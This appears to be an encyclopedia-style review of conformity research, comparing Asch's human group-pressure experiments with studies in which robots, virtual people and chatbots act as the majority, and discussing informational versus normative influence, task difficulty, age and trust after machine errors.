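# Conformity to robots and chatbots compared with human group pressure

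## What conformity is and how it is measured in people

Conformity is a change in a person's answer or behaviour to match that of others. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory for about a century, most often with a task in which a group of people compare the lengths of lines. More recently, researchers have replaced the group with robots, voice assistants and chatbots to test whether people conform to machines as they do to other people. The usual human baseline for this comparison is the error rate from the line task.

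The task dates from the early 1950s. The psychologist Solomon Asch, who invented it, explained in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) why he distrusted earlier experiments. In those, students stated a preference, were told what a majority or an expert supposedly thought, and then moved towards that view. They may have changed their minds or only given the answers they thought a good subject should give. Asch wanted a factual question on which people could agree with the group only by contradicting what they saw.

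### The line experiment

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the procedure in detail. A male student arrives for what he believes is a test of visual judgement and finds other students waiting. They sit down in two rows and leave him the second-to-last seat in the second row. Of the seven to nine people in the group, he is the only real participant. The rest are confederates, who pose as participants and give answers the experimenter has scripted.

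The experimenter shows the group a card with a single vertical line and another with three numbered lines, one of which matches it in length. Each person in turn calls out the number of the matching line, and the participant answers after hearing nearly everyone else. Everybody answers correctly for two rounds, but in the third, the confederates, who are working with the experimenter, one after another match a 3-inch line with one of 3¾ inches.

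They did this on 12 of the 18 rounds, known as the critical trials, and their errors ranged from three quarters of an inch to an inch and three quarters. They answered correctly on the other six, which kept them believable. They had instructions to speak clearly, not to look straight at the participant and not to act surprised at what he said. The experimenter wrote down every answer without comment. Nobody argued with the participant or laughed at him, so whatever pressure he felt came from the disagreement alone.

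For comparison, 37 students from a similar college judged the same lines and wrote down their answers without knowing what their neighbours had put. They erred on 0.7% of the critical trials, and 35 of them made no mistakes. This near-zero baseline lets an experimenter attribute almost every error in the main experiment to the group.

In that main experiment, 123 men gave wrong answers on 36.8% of the critical trials. Individual results varied widely, with 29 men never erring, six erring on all 12 critical trials, and a median of three errors. Nearly two thirds of the answers were correct, and Asch concluded that the lines themselves influenced the men more than the majority did. About three quarters of the men gave way at least once, and some researchers report that share of people instead of the share of wrong answers. The two measures differ considerably for a replication in Bosnia and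 Herzegovina. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite an error rate of 35%, while Capuano and Chekroun (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, give a conformity rate of 59%, counting everyone who yielded even once.

### The human baseline

Asch's figure is somewhat high. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments that used a similar line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. The average error rate was 29%, and single experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. The average was 25% in the strict replications, which used Asch's exact lines and live confederates. They also found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and that it was higher in countries whose culture puts the group before the individual.

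Some of that spread is due to chance. Bond and Smith put the margin of error around one of Asch's early results at ten percentage points either way, so two runs of the same experiment could easily produce rates of 27% and 37%. If a study seats a few dozen people among robots and finds a somewhat lower rate than Asch's, that difference alone doesn't show that robots produce less conformity than people do.

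The best recent human figure comes from the University of Bern, where Franzen and Mader ran the experiment in 2021 with five confederates and one real participant per group. They kept 202 participants after exclusions. Without payment, the error rate on the six critical trials was 33%. Among participants randomly assigned to receive one Swiss franc for each correct answer, it was 25%. The payment reduced the effect but left most of it in place. Franzen and Mader acknowledge that one franc is a small sum, and a larger one might do more.

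The same participants then answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, again after hearing the confederates. The confederates said yes to a question in some sessions and no in others. 72% of participants favoured more power for trade unions when the confederates favoured it, compared with 29% when the confederates opposed it. Support for giving the federal government more power was 27% and 3%, respectively. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions.

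Franzen and Mader note that this closely matches the result for lines, but the two numbers measure different things. The line figure shows how far people moved in one direction from a baseline of almost no errors. The opinion figure is the difference between the answers of people pushed towards yes and those of people pushed towards no, with no baseline from people answering alone. If the push was equally strong in both directions, each moved about 19 people in a hundred. That is still a large effect for a few strangers who gave no reasons, on questions the participants may not have thought much about before.

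### What strengthens and weakens the pressure

Asch varied the size of the majority from one person to 15. A single opponent produced errors on 3.6% of critical trials, two opponents on 13.6% and three on 31.8%. After that the rate changed little, at 37.1% with seven opponents and 31.2% with 15. Many later experimenters have used only three confederates for this reason. The evidence that the effect stops growing at three is weaker than textbooks suggest, since Bond and Smith found that a straight line fitted the pooled American studies about as well as two formulas in which each extra person adds less.

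Whether a majority is unanimous matters more than how large it is. When one other person in the room gave the correct answers, participants erred only a quarter as often as they did against a united majority. They felt warmly towards this partner but denied that he was the reason for their independence. To test whether the partner helped only because he was right, Asch also used dissenters who were wrong. In one version, the majority chose a moderately wrong line, the dissenter chose the worst one, and errors fell to 9%. Breaking the agreement can therefore help others say what they see, even when the dissenter is plainly wrong.

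People conform more again after they lose an ally. In another variant, the partner answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority. During those six trials, 18 of 27 participants never yielded. Once he switched, errors rose immediately to about the level of people who had never had a partner. They rose less if he instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. Researchers have since tested whether a lone dissenter among chatbots has a similar effect.

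Conformity also depends on who hears the answer. Asch arranged for 14 students to arrive late, so they had to write down their answers while the confederates called theirs out. The error rate dropped to 12.5%. None of the students copied the majority when it picked the worst line, although some compromised by choosing the less inaccurate of the two wrong lines. Their answers were still not truly private, because all but one assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheets with the majority's answers.

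Bond and Smith, by contrast, found no significant difference in conformity between experiments in which the majority learned the participant's answer and those in which it did not. But the majority did not learn the answer in only 14 of their 133 experiments, and these differed from the rest in other ways too. Asch's comparison changed little except that participants wrote their answers, but it included very few people. Several newer experiments in the review by Capuano and Chekroun also found more conformity in public answers than in private ones, and more face to face than through a computer. On balance, an audience seems to add to the pressure, but nobody has established by how much.

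### Two reasons to go along

The standard explanation for why an audience affects conformity comes from Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, which separated two kinds of influence that earlier work had not distinguished. Under normative influence, a person conforms to be accepted or to avoid disapproval. Under informational influence, a person conforms because other people's answers are evidence about what is true.

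A new employee is in a meeting where five colleagues say a project will be finished by June. She had privately estimated September, but when her turn comes she says June. She may have decided that their agreement is good evidence, since they know the firm and she does not, and changed her estimate to June. Or she may still expect September and not want to be the awkward one in her first week. Her answer is the same either way, and the difference shows only later, for instance in when she books her summer holiday.

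Psychologists distinguish public compliance, agreeing aloud while privately keeping one's own view, from private acceptance, coming to believe the answer one has adopted. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* links private acceptance to informational influence, and the wish to belong to normative influence. This works as a rule of thumb, but the cases in Asch's interviews are less tidy. Some of those who yielded had quickly decided "I am wrong, they are right". Others took their disagreement with the group as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. Some participants came to believe that the majority was correct but kept contradicting it because they felt obliged to report what they saw.

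Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two influences experimentally. They had 101 students judge lines over two series, with 24 critical trials in total. Some sat with three confederates, as in Asch's experiments. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and saw lights that supposedly showed the choices of three fellow participants. On average, participants made 7.08 errors that followed the group when face to face and 5.92 when behind partitions.

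Deutsch and Gerard attributed the drop to weaker normative influence and suggested that much of the remaining conformity was informational, meaning that people treated the lights as evidence of the correct answer. This reading is reasonable, but some fear of disapproval probably persisted behind the partitions, because questionnaires afterwards showed that many participants had not realised their answers were anonymous.

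A third condition makes the normative side much clearer. The experimenters kept the partitions and lights but promised theatre tickets to the members of the five most accurate groups out of 20, with every wrong answer counting against the whole group. Errors more than doubled, to 12.47. Nearly half of these participants said, without being asked, that they felt an obligation to the others, and they acted on it by joining in mistakes that lowered everyone's chance of the prize.

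Writing down one's own answer first had the opposite effect. When participants did so on a signed sheet that the experimenter would collect, errors in the face-to-face setting fell from 7.08 to 2.52. Research on machines often uses an advice task, in which a person answers, sees advice, and answers again, so that the experimenter can measure the change. Because the first answer is itself a small commitment, an advice task may show less yielding than a line task would with the same people and the same source of influence.

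Rewards for accuracy are another way to separate the motives. When correct answers earn money, people who conform only to avoid embarrassment should conform less, while people who treat the group as evidence should rely on it more if the question is hard. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues in which participants identified figures in an eyewitness test alongside two confederates who gave wrong answers. The prospect of $20 for the best scores cut conformity by about half when the test was easy and raised it when the test was difficult. The experiment had only 90 participants across four conditions, so this reversal needs more support.

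### Why machines are a test case

Deutsch and Gerard mentioned machines once, in an example where someone judges which of two lines is longer in an optical illusion and a measuring instrument with a perfect record gives the opposite answer. The person might well change their mind, but Deutsch and Gerard thought this could hardly count as normative influence "except in the most indirect sense". The instrument provides evidence but does not disapprove of anyone who ignores it.

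If robots and chatbots exert informational influence without social pressure, researchers can use them to study it alone, which they cannot do with a human group. An experimenter could replace the confederates with machines and attribute any drop in conformity to normative influence. This works only if people trust the machine's judgement as much as they would trust a fellow student's. A participant who doubts that a robot can see the lines properly will ignore it for that reason, and the experiment will then overstate normative influence.

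There is also evidence that people respond socially to machines. Nass (1992), in a talk at Stanford University titled *Computers Are Social Actors*, reported experiments in which experienced computer users applied social rules to computers, such as the rule that praise from others is worth more than self-praise. The title became the name of a hypothesis, which Reeves and Nass (1996) put in its strongest form in *The Media Equation*. They argued that people's dealings with computers and television are "fundamentally social and natural", and that neither age nor education nor careful thought eliminates this.

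One of the group's best-known experiments concerned politeness. A computer tutored people, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Some people then rated the tutor on the same computer, and others did so on a different computer across the room or on paper. Those who used the same computer gave it higher ratings, much as people do when a teacher asks them face to face, but they firmly denied being polite to it. Nass and Moon (2000) attributed such results to habit in *Machines and Mindlessness*. They argued that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers" without necessarily believing that the computer has feelings to be hurt.

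If the hypothesis is right and people apply the social rules of human groups to machines, they should sometimes go along with a group of machines even when they can plainly see the answer. They should also do so more when the machines appear to register their answers than when they answer in private. If machines are only instruments, as Deutsch and Gerard supposed, people should follow them when the question is hard and the machine seems competent, but hardly at all on Asch's line task. Experimenters have since run that task with robots in place of the human confederates.

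Other work from the same period suggests that people do not treat computers and humans entirely alike. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to defer to or please an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. In an experiment by Schechtman, participants held a typed conversation with a program that gave scripted replies. Those who believed they were writing to a person in the next room did much more to build a relationship. The strongest version of the hypothesis does not predict these differences.

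Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, considered whether users who seem to treat a computer socially are really responding to the unseen person who programmed it. Asch's line task also has a person behind it, the experimenter, but participants can see him. Asch called the experimenter "a third force" in the room and noticed that participants searched his face for a reaction. Some of those who yielded told Asch that they had not wanted to spoil his results. When robots replace the other group members, the experimenter is still there to read out the instructions and write down the answers.

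## Robot groups that give obviously wrong answers

Asch's line task is useful for comparing robots with people because it is easy. Someone who can see which line matches doesn't need the group's opinion, so researchers treat conformity on easy lines as mainly normative. When they replace the human confederates with robots, they are testing whether people mind contradicting a machine out loud. This reasoning holds only if participants find the task easy, which experimenters check by having other people do it alone.

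### Four robots and the English past tense

Brandstetter and colleagues (2014), in *A peer pressure experiment*, seated adults with either four people or four Naos, humanoid robots 58 cm tall. Participants conformed to the people but not to the robots, both when judging lines and in a language task, whether the right answer was clear or doubtful.

*Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016) is a later, more detailed article from the same laboratory at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. It describes the same tasks and nearly the same set-up, and Brandstetter is a co-author. The two articles probably share data, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

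The 2016 article covers 78 students: 23 sat with four human confederates, 19 sat with four robots, and two groups of 18 worked alone, one on the lines and the other on the language task. The experimenters dressed each robot differently and gave it the recorded voice of one of the actors who played the human confederates. The robots turned their heads to greet the participant, then answered three practice questions correctly to show that they could do the task. After that they chose the wrong line every time, whereas Asch's confederates had been right on a third of the rounds. On the easy lines, students made errors 2% of the time when alone and 1% with the robots.

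In the language task, a screen showed five verbs, and each member of the group read one aloud and gave its past tense. The participant always went last. The confederates added "-ed" to every verb, including those that never take it, so "run" became "runned". Because each person had a different verb, participants could not repeat the previous answer and had to pick up the pattern. For verbs with only an irregular past tense, participants used the "-ed" form 6% of the time alone, 11% with robots and 27% with people. For verbs that allow both forms, such as "dived" and "dove", the figures were 39%, 43% and 59%.

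The verbs also help to rule out the simpler explanation that hearing an ending repeatedly brought it to mind more readily, without any social pressure. If that were the whole explanation, the robots should have had about as much effect as the people, especially since they spoke with the same voices. But native speakers said things like "runned" and "goed" far more often among people, so who was speaking evidently mattered to them.

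Beckner and colleagues had expected the robots to have some influence, though less than people. They suggest that the students did not think the robots had "a capacity for social pressure", and that participants might see a robot as a peer if it chatted with them beforehand or showed that it was good with language.

The result leaves open whether robots have an effect. Both verb figures are slightly higher for students with robots than for students working alone, but 19 people are too few to tell whether that is chance. On the items with a clear answer, given the margin of error, the odds of a conforming answer with robots could be anywhere from about a third of the odds when alone to about nine times those odds. The difference between robots and people is much more certain, since students with human confederates differed significantly both from those with robots and from those working alone.

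Four small robots may have been too few. Shiomi and Hagita (2016), in *Do Synchronized Multiple Robots Exert Peer Pressure?*, used six, each 28 cm tall, and a seventh to ask the questions. Twenty adults judged lines alone, after the robots had answered one by one, and after the robots had answered in unison. They felt more pressure when the robots answered in unison, though the average rating was still below the middle of the scale, and several described the synchronized robots as cute. They also made somewhat more errors in this condition than when alone, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

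Shiomi and Hagita found no significant conformity, but their experiment is weak evidence about robots that give obviously wrong answers. The lines differed by only one to three millimetres and participants sat 1.8 metres away, so the correct answers were not obvious. The test for conformity also compared robots answering in unison with robots taking turns, so it could not show whether people gave the robots' answers more often in either condition than they would have alone.

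### Adults and children with three robots

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018), conducted in Plymouth, England. It randomly assigned 60 adults aged 18 to 69 to judge lines alone, with three human confederates, or with three Nao robots. The experiment used Asch's line lengths and his pattern of 12 critical trials out of 18, with the lines shown on a television screen. The participant always answered last.

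The experimenters tried to make the robots seem like individuals by naming them Snap, Crackle and Pop and giving each its own eye colour and pitch of voice. The robots blinked, moved their fingers, paused for about a second before answering, and sometimes looked at the participant afterwards. The experimenter made eye contact with both the robots and the participant while explaining the task. Adults read beforehand that the study was about visual discrimination in humans and robots, which explained why the robots were there.

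Adults who sat with people made significantly more errors on the critical trials than adults who worked alone, and 83% of those errors matched the confederates' answer. Adults who sat with robots did no worse than those who worked alone. The three groups performed about equally well on the trials where the confederates answered correctly, so the presence of others did not by itself reduce accuracy.

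But the human confederates had only a modest effect. Judging from the statistics that Vollmer and colleagues report, the 20 adults in this condition made 35 errors on 240 critical trials, and 29 of those errors matched the group's answer. They therefore conformed on about 12% of trials, roughly half the 25% average that Bond and Smith found for strict replications of Asch. If robots had an effect half as strong, it would have been hard to detect with 20 people.

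The same team then tested 43 children aged seven to nine in an empty classroom at their school, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. The children scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots, according to the University of Plymouth. Those with the robots did worse than those alone only when the robots were wrong. When the robots were right, they did slightly better, though that difference could be due to chance. This pattern makes it unlikely that the children did worse simply because the robots' novelty distracted them.

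On critical trials with the robots, 74% of the children's errors matched the robots' answer. Journalists have sometimes reported this as a much larger effect. Bower wrote in *Science News* that the children agreed with three-quarters of the robots' wrong answers. Andrews, in *Children Give in to Robot Peer Pressure*, correctly described the figure as a share of the children's errors. The figure is also not the share of children who conformed, which Vollmer and colleagues do not report.

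The counts can again be reconstructed from the reported statistics. The 22 children gave 264 answers on critical trials. Of these, 65 were wrong, and 48 of the wrong answers matched the robots. The children therefore repeated the robots' mistake about 18% of the time, but some of these matches would have happened without any influence. Each card had two wrong lines, so a child choosing between them at random would have matched the robots on half of all errors. The 12-percentage-point fall in the score is probably the best single estimate of the robots' effect.

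The effect is real but harder to interpret than the adult result. Children working alone got 13% of the answers wrong, while Asch's students working alone got 0.7% of critical trials wrong, so some of the lines were evidently not obvious to some children. A child who is unsure may copy a robot because it seems likely to be right, which would make the influence informational. Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests* described the children as doubting themselves and looking to the robots for guidance. This may be true, but the experimenters gave the children no questionnaire, and the answers alone cannot show whether it is.

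### Virtual people

Virtual reality lets researchers replace the confederates with computer-controlled figures that look human, which removes the objection that small robots resemble toys. *Asch conformity experiment using immersive virtual reality* (Kyrlitsias and Michael-Grigoriou, 2018) describes two such experiments in Cyprus. Participants wore a headset that placed them at the end of a row of virtual people in a classroom. The cards with the lines stayed in view while everyone answered.

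In Kyrlitsias and Michael-Grigoriou's initial experiment, 13 people sat with five virtual confederates and nine sat alone. The confederates gave wrong answers on eight of the 12 cards. The 22 participants made only three errors in 264 answers, so there was almost no conformity. But participants who sat with the confederates took longer to answer when the confederates gave a wrong answer right after a correct one. Kyrlitsias and Michael-Grigoriou interpreted this delay as a sign of social pressure. It could equally reflect surprise, and the pattern is based on average times for only 11 cards.

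They then built more realistic figures with moving lips and eyes, and recruited 52 new participants. Four of the 52 followed the confederates to a wrong answer at least once, and the researchers concluded that virtual people can cause conformity. The 52 include a control group whose confederates were never wrong, so the overall rate of 8% understates the effect. The reported averages imply that about 25 people heard wrong answers, which would mean that about one in six of them conformed at least once, compared with about three quarters of Asch's students. Counted by answers, the rate was seven out of about 200, or 3.5%. Most of these errors came early, and none came on the last three critical trials.

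In this experiment, unlike in the robot studies, the researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the virtual figures and told others that people in other laboratories did. They detected no difference in conformity between the two groups, but with only four conformers they had little chance of finding one. Even participants who supposedly believed they were among real people almost always contradicted them, so the low rate of conformity may have less to do with machines than with the headset. Kyrlitsias and Michael-Grigoriou point out that participants spoke through avatars that did not resemble them, which gave them some anonymity.

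A follow-up study, *Social Conformity in Immersive Virtual Environments* (Kyrlitsias, Michael-Grigoriou and colleagues, 2020), found clearer conformity. It showed each card for only five seconds and had everyone, virtual or real, begin by stating their name, age and occupation. The 38 participants saw the critical cards twice, once after the virtual figures had answered correctly and once after they had answered wrongly, and made significantly more errors after the wrong answers. The study made the task harder and removed anonymity at the same time, so either change could explain the clearer conformity. In a doctoral thesis, Kyrlitsias classes the result as informational conformity, arguing that people who could no longer check the lines had more reason to rely on the others.

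### One robot in a human group

*Adults still can't resist* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2022), whose title replies directly to Vollmer's, contrasts with these mostly negative results for adults. Qin, Chen and colleagues argue that a lone person is unlikely to face a group of robots, and that people will more often meet one robot among several humans. They ran the line task with a group of that kind and concluded that a single robot does elicit normative conformity in adults.

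The two findings are compatible because Vollmer and colleagues tested whether people will follow a majority made up of robots, while Qin and colleagues tested whether a robot can count as a member of a mostly human majority. Later authors have blurred this difference. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025), for example, lists Qin's article among studies in which people conformed to a group of robots.

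In a mixed group, the human members also exert pressure, so a high error rate is weak evidence of the robot's influence unless the same humans produce a lower rate without it. In Qin's article, participants conformed less and were more accurate when the robot broke with the majority and gave the right answer, though a human dissenter helped somewhat more. Participants therefore can't have been ignoring the robot. But a person could welcome a robot's support in saying what they see and still not be embarrassed to contradict three robots.

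The studies differ most obviously in the make-up of the group, but other differences could explain why only some researchers find conformity to machines.

Task difficulty probably matters a good deal. Adults resisted the robots most clearly when they could check the answer themselves, while Salomons (2018) found conformity to robots in a game with no clearly correct answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which reviews this research, likewise concludes that people conform less to robots and virtual figures than to humans in simple perceptual tasks, but that robots gain informational influence when uncertainty is high. Difficulty does not fully explain the results, though, because Beckner's students resisted the robots even on ambiguous items, where people swayed them.

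The robots' behaviour is a weaker explanation for why adults did not conform. Vollmer's robots blinked, paused and looked at the participant, and Beckner's greeted people in human voices, yet neither group had a detectable effect on adults' answers. The psychologist Paul Harris, whom Bower interviewed, wondered whether finer control of a robot's movements and voice might eventually lead even adults to defer to it, which remains possible.

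None of the robots in these line experiments had a real conversation with the participant before the test. Asch's confederates were strangers too, but a brief wait in the same room was enough for them to exert pressure. People seem to give other humans this influence automatically, while a robot may have to gain it. None of these experiments tested that by letting only some participants get to know the robots beforehand.

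Vollmer and colleagues suggest that people in more collectivist societies might yield more to robots, as Bond and Smith found they do to human groups. The robot experiments took place in different countries but also used different machines, tasks and measures, so comparing their results would not show whether culture has an effect.

Small samples limit all of these studies. Vollmer and colleagues calculated that their adult experiment had a 78% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect, so it had a good chance of missing a small one. The evidence supports the claim that adults conform much less to robots than to people when the answer is obvious, but it does not rule out some conformity to robots.

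### Why children might differ from adults

Part of the explanation may be that young children conform more readily to groups in general. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* cites an experiment by Walker and Andrade in which 85% of children aged three to five deferred to three classmates on Asch's task, compared with 42% of those aged six to eight. If conformity declines with age whether the group is human or robot, robots that exert too little pressure to influence adults might still influence children.

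Vollmer proposed a reason more specific to machines, telling Bower that children may see a robot as "a social character" where adults see a machine. On this view, the experiment did not test the same thing in both groups, because only the children believed they were in the presence of others. This would also limit the computers-are-social-actors hypothesis, which is supposed to apply to people of every age. Vollmer and colleagues say that adults can inhibit the normative influence of robots, but their data do not show whether adults suppressed an urge to agree or never felt one.

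Another possibility, suggested by Bielefeld University, where Vollmer worked, is that the Naos were too small to influence adults. The article similarly notes that people conform more to those who resemble them, so adults might respond only to adult-sized robots. The experimenters seated the robots on boxes for the adults to keep the difference in face height about the same as for the children, but the robots were still only 58 cm tall.

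The children may also have been deferring to the adult in the room. They were at school, and a grown-up had told them that this was an "eye test" and treated the robots as proper participants. Vollmer and colleagues accept that the experimenter's authority may have made the robots more influential, but reply that the pressure still reached the children through the robots. This is a fair answer for a parent or a school, since any robot in a classroom will have an adult's endorsement. It is less satisfying as an explanation of the difference between children and adults, because a child might trust a recording or a printed answer sheet just as much if a teacher had introduced it.

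The researchers also analysed the adults and the children as separate experiments, run in different places with different instructions. They found a significant effect in the children but not in the adults, and they report no direct test of whether the two effects differ. The contrast in the article's title is plausible and fits what is known about age and conformity, but it is based on 20 adults and 22 children who sat with the same three robots.

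The study's largest gap is that no child sat with other children, so it is impossible to say whether the robots exerted as much pressure as classmates would have, or only a fraction of it. Vollmer and colleagues left this condition out because all but one child in each group would have had to act convincingly. Hanayama and Mori avoided this problem by using a visual trick to show one child slightly different lines from the other three, so the majority disagreed without having to act. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* also describes their work.

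It is also unclear at what age people stop conforming to robots. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) note that adolescents are a natural middle case. They had 22 secondary school students solve a geometry problem with a robot that defended a wrong solution. Fourteen sided with the robot, three of them immediately and eleven after a debate. The problem was much harder than comparing lines and the robot gave reasons, so the result is better evidence about persuasion than about when conformity to robots ends.

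It is also unclear whether the children in Plymouth believed the robots. Asking them afterwards may not be reliable. In *Who will you imitate?*, a study of a school game with a Nao, children said they had copied the robot's odd movements more than the video showed. Watching what children do is more reliable. Corriveau and Harris found that children who had repeated an adult majority's wrong answer about the longest line went back to their own judgement when they had to choose a line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit. The Plymouth study did not give children a similar task after the robots had spoken.

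## Machines as a source of information when the answer is uncertain

A second opinion, even a robot's, becomes useful when people see the lines they are judging for only a moment, or when a question has no answer that anyone can check. People who conform for this reason should move their answers further towards a machine's when the task is harder, when they think the machine is good at it, and when they have not just seen it make a mistake.

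Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) add time pressure to these conditions in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*. González-Oliveras and colleagues note that the person must also care about being right. Baron's eyewitness experiment fits this, since the prospect of money raised conformity only on the difficult version of the test.

Some questions are hard because nobody could work out the answer in the time allowed, such as how many dots flashed on a screen. Others are hard because they have no correct answer, such as what a painting expresses. Researchers usually call the first kind of task objective and the second subjective. Asch's line comparisons are also objective, but anyone can check them, so the label alone doesn't show how much help a person needs.

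### A guessing game with three robots

Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, suspected that earlier robot experiments had found no conformity because the answers were too obvious. Asch's students were torn because they trusted both their own eyes and those of their fellow students. People who sit with robots trust their own eyes just as much but have less reason to trust the group. Salomons and colleagues therefore used a version of Dixit, a card game with dreamlike drawings, to make people less sure of themselves.

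Thirty people each played 20 rounds of a game with three toy robots, which were 15 cm tall and shaped like snowmen. Each robot had its own name, clothes and voice. A fourth robot, shown on a screen, ran the game. It opened each round with a word, such as "irony", and the participant gave a preliminary answer by choosing the best match from six drawings on a tablet.

For half the participants, a shared screen then showed how many players had picked each card, but not who had picked it. The other 15, the control group, saw only the cards. Everyone then gave a final answer, keeping or changing their first choice. Finally, the fourth robot announced the correct card, and the screen showed each player's final choice by name.

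Six of the rounds were critical. In these, the software waited for the participant to choose a card and then had all three robots pick a different but reasonable one. The participant's card was correct in three of these rounds and the robots' card in the other three. The robots stayed silent during these rounds so that they could not persuade anyone by talking.

The 15 participants who saw the robots' choices switched to match them on 28.9% of critical rounds (26 switches), while the 15 in the control group changed their answers on 5.6% (five switches). Two thirds of those who saw the choices switched at least once, compared with one fifth of the control group.

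The 29% that Salomons and colleagues report is hardly comparable to Asch's 37%, although they describe the two as similar. Asch's students gave up an answer they could see was right, while these players exchanged one plausible card for another. Nobody played the game with three people in place of the robots, so the experiment can't show whether a human group would have had more influence.

Most of the conformity seems to have been informational. When asked whether the robots had made them change an answer and why, 69% of participants who saw the choices mentioned the robots' intelligence or the wisdom of the group, and nobody mentioned peer pressure. One participant wrote, "I wasn't sure and they all seemed sure".

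The critical round with the word "control" is better evidence that people used the robots as a source of information. Every participant chose a drawing of a hand holding a tornado, and nobody switched to the robots' card. The robots swayed people on ambiguous rounds but had no effect when the answer seemed clear. Social pressure may still have played some part, because participants who saw the robots' choices reported more pressure than the control group, and those who felt more pressure switched more often.

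Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues followed up with a larger experiment, reported in *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*. They had 63 people play a subjective game with three robots and varied how much participants knew about the robots' answers. Those who knew more conformed more, as they should if they were using the answers as evidence.

People who knew they were in the minority also conformed more. They reported more pressure too, and the more pressure they felt, the more often they switched. Salomons and colleagues concluded that robots cause both informational and normative conformity. The evidence for normative conformity is weaker, because learning that everyone else disagrees also gives people a reason to think they have made a mistake.

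### After a visible mistake

The 2018 game revealed the correct card at the end of every round, so participants could see how often the robots were right. Those who had switched to the robots' card and were right switched again on the next critical round 55% of the time. Those who had switched and were wrong did so only 29% of the time, close to the rate of about 25% among people who had kept their own card on the previous critical round. Of the participants who followed the robots and were wrong, 56% never followed them again. One said they had stopped paying attention to the robots, which were "mostly wrong anyway", although the robots were right on half of the critical rounds.

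These percentages are based on only about ten participants who ever switched, so the 56% is probably five out of nine. The "control" round may also exaggerate the effect, because anyone the robots had misled on the critical round just before it would have appeared to lose trust in them even if their trust had not changed.

The drop is still what other research would predict. People tend to favour a human's judgement over a computer's, especially after seeing the computer make a mistake, a tendency called algorithm aversion. They also often hold algorithms to stricter standards than they hold people, as Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026) note in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*. The card game had no human group, so it can't show whether robots lose more influence than people would for the same mistake.

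*Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021) cites several studies in which people quickly lost confidence in a robot that failed, but also several in which people kept following a robot that had already proved unreliable.

Their own experiment tested what happens when nobody reveals the right answer. Two red dots flashed one after the other, each for a fifth of a second, and participants had to reproduce the distance between them. They then saw a partner's estimate and could settle on any point between it and their own. Of the 75 participants, 25 believed their partner was a person in a nearby room, 25 that it was the humanoid robot iCub, and 25 a computer. The same algorithm generated the partner's estimates for all three groups.

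Zonca and colleagues measured influence as how far participants moved from their first estimate towards a partner's, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who first answered 10 cm, saw a partner's estimate of 12 cm and settled on 10.5 cm would score 25%. Participants moved further towards the robot than towards any other partner, but this difference shrank over the 66 trials.

In that time participants saw only how far apart the two estimates were, not how accurate either was. They may have counted that disagreement against their partner. On average, the partner's estimates were off by about 10% of the length and the participants' own by about 20%, yet participants in all three groups rated themselves as more accurate. A machine can apparently lose influence just by disagreeing with people who overrate their own judgement, even if it makes no bad mistake.

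People may have trusted the robot more at first mainly because they had met it, rather than because it was a robot. Before the game, iCub turned its head to follow participants, greeted them by voice and with a wave, and told them they would play together. Participants paired with a person or a computer had no such meeting and never saw their partner.

### Harder questions

Hertz and Wiese tested the effect of difficulty directly by giving people an easy and a more ambiguous version of a line-judgement task, with human, robot or computer partners. People conformed a little to all three kinds of partner, and more on the ambiguous version. Human-likeness made no difference, although the researchers had expected more conformity to the more human-looking partners.

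This supports the prediction about difficulty, but it is weaker evidence that machines are as influential as people. If even the human partners had little effect, the machines had little human influence to match. The result also conflicts with the past-tense experiment by Beckner and colleagues, in which people swayed the students on ambiguous verbs and robots had no detectable effect.

The difficulty of a question also depends on what each person knows. In *Social Conformity to Bots* (2026), 72 students at Heidelberg University answered 23 general-knowledge questions alone and later answered them again after seeing the answers of three bots. The instructions clearly identified them as bots, although each had a nickname and a computer-generated face. Students earned money for correct answers in the second round.

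The study's conformity score is the share of initial disagreements in which a student switched to the bots' answer, minus the share of switches away from an answer the student and the bots had shared. The average was 63.4%. Students who had done worse in the first round conformed more, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about history and geography, the quiz's main subjects, conformed less. This is what one would expect if people used the bots to fill gaps in their knowledge.

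The time limit may have increased the effect, because students had 20 seconds per question in the first round and 10 in the second. The study also had no human comparison group, so the high figure doesn't show that bots are more persuasive than people.

People who know little are still selective about which of a machine's answers they rely on. *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* describes three experiments that gave people different clues to how reliable an AI was. When each answer came with an estimate of how likely it was to be right, people with poor knowledge relied more on the AI's answers only if the estimates were highest. When the estimates matched the AI's real accuracy, they also relied more on answers with medium estimates. People treated a human source in much the same way.

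### Who seems better at the task

Hertz and Wiese ran another experiment in 2018 with analytical and social tasks. Before answering, participants saw the responses of a human, a robot or a computer. They conformed about equally to all three on the analytical tasks but more to the human on the social ones.

There are two explanations for this. González-Oliveras and colleagues describe informational influence as similar for computers, robots and humans, and normative influence as stronger for humans. Hertz and Wiese thought that people follow whichever source seems more proficient at the task. If so, humans' greater influence on social tasks would also be informational, because people assume that other people understand social matters better.

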